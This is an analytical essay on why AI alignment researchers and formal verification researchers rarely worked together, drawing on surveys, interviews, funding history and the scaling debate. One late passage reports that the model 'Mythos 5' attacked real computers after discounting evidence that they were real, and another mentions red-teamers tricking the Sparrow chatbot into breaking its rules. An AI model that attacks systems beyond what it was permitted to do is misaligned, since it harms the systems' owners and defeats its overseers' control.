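A ratio of 1 means that authors in A cite B as often as they would if they picked papers at random. Suppose 1,000 alignment papers have 40 references each, and verification papers make up 2% of the computer science papers they could have cited. Random picking would produce 800 references to verification papers. If the actual number were 40, the ratio would be 0.05.

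Specialists mostly cite their own field, so that result would need a comparison, such as the same ratio for alignment and AI ethics. The researchers should also calculate the ratio in both directions, since one community may read the other without being read in return. And they should read a sample of the citations, because one that dismisses formal proof as impractical counts as much as one in a paper that uses a proof. Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy signal.

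Recording where each paper's authors work would show whether the divide is between disciplines or between regions. If American verification researchers cite alignment work as rarely as their European colleagues do, the divide is between disciplines.

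## Surveys and statements: why the communities stayed apart

Paper counts can show that two communities seldom work together, but not why. Verification researchers have answered surveys about their field, and people in both communities have given their reasons in interviews and forum posts. People do not always judge their own motives well, so the most useful evidence comes from those who moved from one community to the other.

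### What verification researchers say

Garavel and colleagues invited 170 specialists to take part in their 2020 survey, and 130 replied, including the Turing Award winners Hoare, Emerson and Sifakis. The organisers chose people who had played a large part in the field, so the answers come more from its leaders than from its ordinary users. When asked whether trustworthy systems can be designed without formal methods, 62.3% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". In fifteen comments, respondents mentioned systems, such as aircraft, that people trust even though their designers did not use formal methods.

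All 130 thought that formal methods definitely or probably improve safety, but only 3.1% called their impact on industrial software a success. Each expert could choose up to 12 reasons why companies do not use them more. These are some of the answers:

| Obstacle | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limits and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
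| The methods do not fit into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| They are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| The methods cover only a small part of the problems | 36.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |
| The methods address the wrong problems | 7.7% |

The experts also criticised their own side. Two-thirds agreed that academics put too little effort into usable tools, and 60.8% agreed that they care too much about novelty. David Dill of Stanford, who helped develop the Reluplex tool for neural networks, went further in a signed statement. He thinks the main barrier is whether the methods are worth their cost when experts use them, rather than training or notation.

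Ninety per cent of respondents expected formal methods to spread in industry. About a third expected no major breakthrough, 30 per cent expected one within ten years, and nobody expected one within two. If AI-written proofs count as a breakthrough, it came six years after the survey.

Only one of the 30 questions mentioned AI, asking whether approaches such as AI or quantum computing would replace formal methods. Ninety-three per cent of respondents said probably or definitely not, and in 38 comments respondents added that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other. In the signed statements, Rajeev Alur wanted to verify systems controlled by neural networks, and Goran Frehse was working on shields. Alessandro Fantechi, who verifies railway signalling, expected engineers to need formal methods to certify AI, but thought this would be very hard because "correctness" is so vague for a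 learned system.

A survey of a wider group, Gleirscher and Marmsoler's *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2020), found a different main obstacle. It collected 216 answers between August 2017 and March 2019, mostly through mailing lists and online groups in Europe and North America. Two-thirds of those who gave a rating called scalability a tough challenge, more than for any other obstacle. Skills and education came second. Experienced users were more likely than beginners to call scalability tough, so inexperience alone does not explain the result. Respondents said their own interest had motivated them more than regulators had, and that they intended to use formal methods more in future. But only about 1% of the people the survey could have reached answered it, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond.

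Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, put some of the 2020 questions to seven engineers at companies such as Philips and ASML. All seven used Dezyne, a Dutch tool that model-checks control software and then generates the code. Five thought it possible to assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts. Dezyne's maker proposed the candidates and employed one of the co-authors, so one would expect more enthusiasm for formal methods, but seven people are too few to generalise from. The engineers mostly coped with scalability by splitting their designs into smaller parts, and one said the main problem was knowing whether he was "modelling the right thing".

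Training may matter less in future. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, predicts that language models will make formal notations easier to understand and reduce the work of building formal models.

### Systems without specifications

One explanation for the separation is that verification researchers work on components with precise specifications, whereas alignment researchers work on general-purpose models that have none. For example, *Safety verification for deep neural networks* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) in effect defines safety for an image classifier as local robustness around a given image. A program can check that property, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a helpful and honest answer.

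A group at DeepMind in London tried to bridge this gap. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behaviour that conflicts with a specification, and describes three ways to deal with bugs. The first is to search for the worst case instead of testing at random. This uncovered failures in minutes that random tests would have taken days to find, and agents that on average navigated mazes as well as people failed completely in some very simple ones. The second is to pass intervals through a network during training, as in the example with two neurons, and adjust the network until even the worst output in the interval is acceptable. The third is formal proof.

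Pushmeet Kohli, who led the group, discussed the missing specifications in the podcast interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He regards training examples as a partial specification, and the problem is to find out whether the machine has learned what people meant or only memorised what they showed it. His group hoped that systems could learn the rest of the specification from feedback.

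Rohin Shah, then an alignment researcher at Berkeley, replied in *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, in his newsletter. He wrote that mistakes by traffic lights can also have very serious consequences, but engineers can probably state formally what they must never do. With advanced AI, "we can't provide a formal specification of what we want". Shah saw this as a different kind of problem from earlier ones in engineering. He thought Kohli would disagree but wasn't sure why.

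The later work of the group's members supports Shah's view. By 2022 two of them, Jonathan Uesato and Po-Sen Huang, had helped build Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained on human feedback. Sparrow had a list of rules in ordinary English, such as not pretending to be human, and people judged whether it had broken them. Testers who tried to trick it into breaking the rules succeeded 8% of the time. In 2026 Kohli helped announce the proofs about Signal's software. Researchers from the same group, at the same company, thus used proof for software and human feedback for a language model. They are only a few people, though, and DeepMind's commercial priorities had also changed.

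The lack of specifications only partly explains the separation, because machine-learning researchers also wanted proofs where the specification was clear. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, concluded of resistance to deliberately altered inputs: "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test."

### Malfunctions and misdirected goals

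The two communities may also fear different things. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. In his statement for the 2020 survey, Allen Emerson wrote that formal methods had so far mostly dealt with "stupidity", meaning programmers' mistakes, and should now do more against "malevolence". By malevolence he meant human attackers, not machines with the wrong goals.

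Philosophers have questioned whether AI safety should have such a narrow focus. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that AI safety researchers tend to define the field's goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems. They would rather include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, proving that a learned braking system is safe counts as AI safety work.

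The best counterexample is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Few groups have worried more about superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, yet MIRI sought out verification researchers early. It published interviews with a professor at Liverpool (*Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, 2014) and a British specialist in medical AI (*John Fox on AI safety*). *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* draws on earlier studies of how to verify adaptive systems such as Mars rovers.

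Fisher's group works on agents whose beliefs, goals and plans are explicit parts of a program, so a model checker can look for any case in which an agent chooses an action it believes to be dangerous. Louise Dennis, who worked on this with Fisher, told AI3SD, a British research network, that she had started with programs that prove mathematical theorems, moved on to verifying software, and now verifies AI systems. A verifier can search these agents for a wrong goal as it would for any other error, but it can't do this for a language model, whose goals are not written down anywhere. The obstacle to using proofs is therefore again the kind of system, rather than the fear of misdirected goals itself.

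Part of the difference may lie in how people present the problem. MIRI (2014) summarised a conversation in which Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that cultural distance was perhaps a bigger obstacle for MIRI than the difficulty of its arguments. He would have started from society's increasing reliance on autonomous systems and asked how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, had already drafted a similar text, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited about the framing.

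Steinhardt went on to do both kinds of work. He co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and, two years later, a paper on a method for training image classifiers with provable robustness.

### Public consortia and private donors

European governments paid for much of the research on verification, while companies and philanthropists paid for most alignment research. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published online by Transformer, reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so non-profit groups turned to donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. One donor, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups concerned with transformative AI, while the European Union gave TAILOR €12 million. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own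 main funder, which makes its criticism of the field more credible.

Donors can influence which ideas become popular. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024) describes how in 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried strengthened effective altruism and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund collapsed with his company within a year, but the effective altruism community continued.

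Philanthropists have also paid for verification. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 projects. These included André Platzer's work at Carnegie Mellon on verifying physical systems controlled by AI, and Ramana Kumar's at Cambridge on applying formal verification to programs that reason about their own reasoning. Kumar had helped develop CakeML, a verified compiler. By 2019 he was at DeepMind, where he helped study how to stop agents from causing harmful side effects, according to the reading list in Wiblin and Harris.

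Public money has also gone to alignment. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose backers include ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It invites mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to work on alignment. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked on human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and before that on neural networks that help theorem provers choose which known facts to use. The Alignment Project is too new to show whether shared funding leads to joint research. The older grants suggest that funding does more to change how many people work on a subject than to keep them from moving to another.

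### Forums and conferences

Ahmed and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers form an "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that they also noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which helps insiders work quickly but makes it harder for outsiders to challenge a claim.

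Alignment researchers most readily give speed as the reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they cannot spend time writing.

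Academics had their own reasons to keep away. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that until recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Verification researchers have strong habits too. In the 2020 survey, respondents wrote 67 comments saying either that careers depend on publishing new results or that nobody pays academics to maintain tools for industry. One expert complained that "academia creates its own bubble", and Transformer says much the same of AI safety.

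Some people crossed between the communities despite these habits. Shah's newsletter for alignment researchers summarised the DeepMind group's work on verification. Dickson's criticism of guaranteed safe AI and Ammann's reply both appeared on LessWrong, one of the alignment researchers' main forums. Several of the people who crossed over did so in or near London, where DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and several universities with verification groups are close together. Separate venues prolonged the disagreement, though they probably did not cause it. In 2019, for example, Shah summarised Kohli's position accurately without knowing the reason for it.

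### Access to large models

Few universities can afford to train a leading model. Transformer estimates that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

Access has been less important for verification than this suggests. Kohli's group worked inside one of the leading companies, but in 2019 it wrote that proof methods did not scale easily to modern networks, which may have hundreds of millions of parameters. A 2021 talk abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory, about work with the same DeepMind team, described several advances but said finding methods both precise and scalable had remained a challenge. At Oxford, Kwiatkowska had called the size of networks "prohibitive"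 when they had millions of neurons.

GPT-2 has been publicly available since 2019, but in 2026 the Munich group could certify its smallest version only against tiny changes, so access to a larger model would not have helped. Access matters much more for research on how models behave. METR's investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts to find out what the company's agents had done, and a university group could not have obtained them without OpenAI's permission.

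### Whether scaling would be enough

Neurosymbolic researchers had a further reason to keep their distance from the companies. They expected that *scaling* (training larger models on more data with more computing power) would not produce reliable reasoning. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb argued in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020) that neural networks need a sound symbolic component if people are to trust and understand them. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for hybrid systems with built-in knowledge and explicit reasoning in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), and published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022.

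The best-known reply predates both. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods with more computing power keep overtaking them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the effect for language models. If a model has N parameters and enough training data, then

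L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where L is the average error in predicting the next token and N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the error by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that such a regularity may not last.

A falling average error does not guarantee reliable reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete a 1,000-step argument without a mistake only 37% of the time. If a program checked every step, the model could retry each one until the checker accepted it. Even a model that was right only half the time would then need about 2,000 attempts in total to complete all 1,000 steps.

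The results of 2026 settle part of the dispute. Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and in November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with help from an AI model. These proofs show that large neural networks can reason at a very high level. Marcus had already argued in 2025 that the leading systems owed some of their success to symbolic tools, such as the programs they write and run, and a language model with a proof checker fits the broad definition of neurosymbolic AI. But Lean only checks proofs, and the models acquired their ability through general training, as Sutton would have predicted. As far as the companies have described these systems, nobody built logical rules into the networks, which much neurosymbolic research had tried to do.

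Garcez, Lamb and Marcus have a better case on reliability. Mythos 5, which comes from the same company as the proof of Fermat's theorem, attacked real computers after discounting evidence that they were real. There was no checker to reject that reasoning. Newer models behaved better in simulations of the incident, so further training helps, but it has not produced anything like the guarantee that a proof checker gives.

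### Convenient explanations

Most of these explanations suit the people who give them. Academics who cite lack of access can blame companies, and alignment researchers who cite urgency can excuse themselves from writing for sceptical reviewers. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons he had heard from alignment researchers for not publishing at machine-learning conferences, and Transformer repeats his list. The researchers said that they were busy and that nobody wanted to do it. They also said that they did not know how to write such papers and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, reasons that have nothing to do with how soon powerful AI will arrive.

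Dill's explanation, that formal methods often cost more than they are worth, fits the earlier evidence better than engineers' lack of training does, though it is less flattering to his own field, verification. The seven Dezyne users knew their tool and liked it, but most still did not think formal methods were indispensable. Companies took up proofs of ordinary software on a large scale once AI had made them cheap.

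The lack of specifications could also be an excuse, since it spares each community from learning the other's methods. But Fantechi and Shah both regarded it as a serious difficulty, even though Fantechi's field would gain if formal methods could easily certify AI. Uesato and Huang, who knew how to prove properties of networks, used human judges when they worked on a chatbot. This evidence makes the lack of specifications the best supported of the five explanations for why the communities stayed apart in the years when alignment researchers mostly studied what models say. It is a weaker reason now that the models act as agents, because engineers can state exactly which computers an agent may contact and which files it may change.
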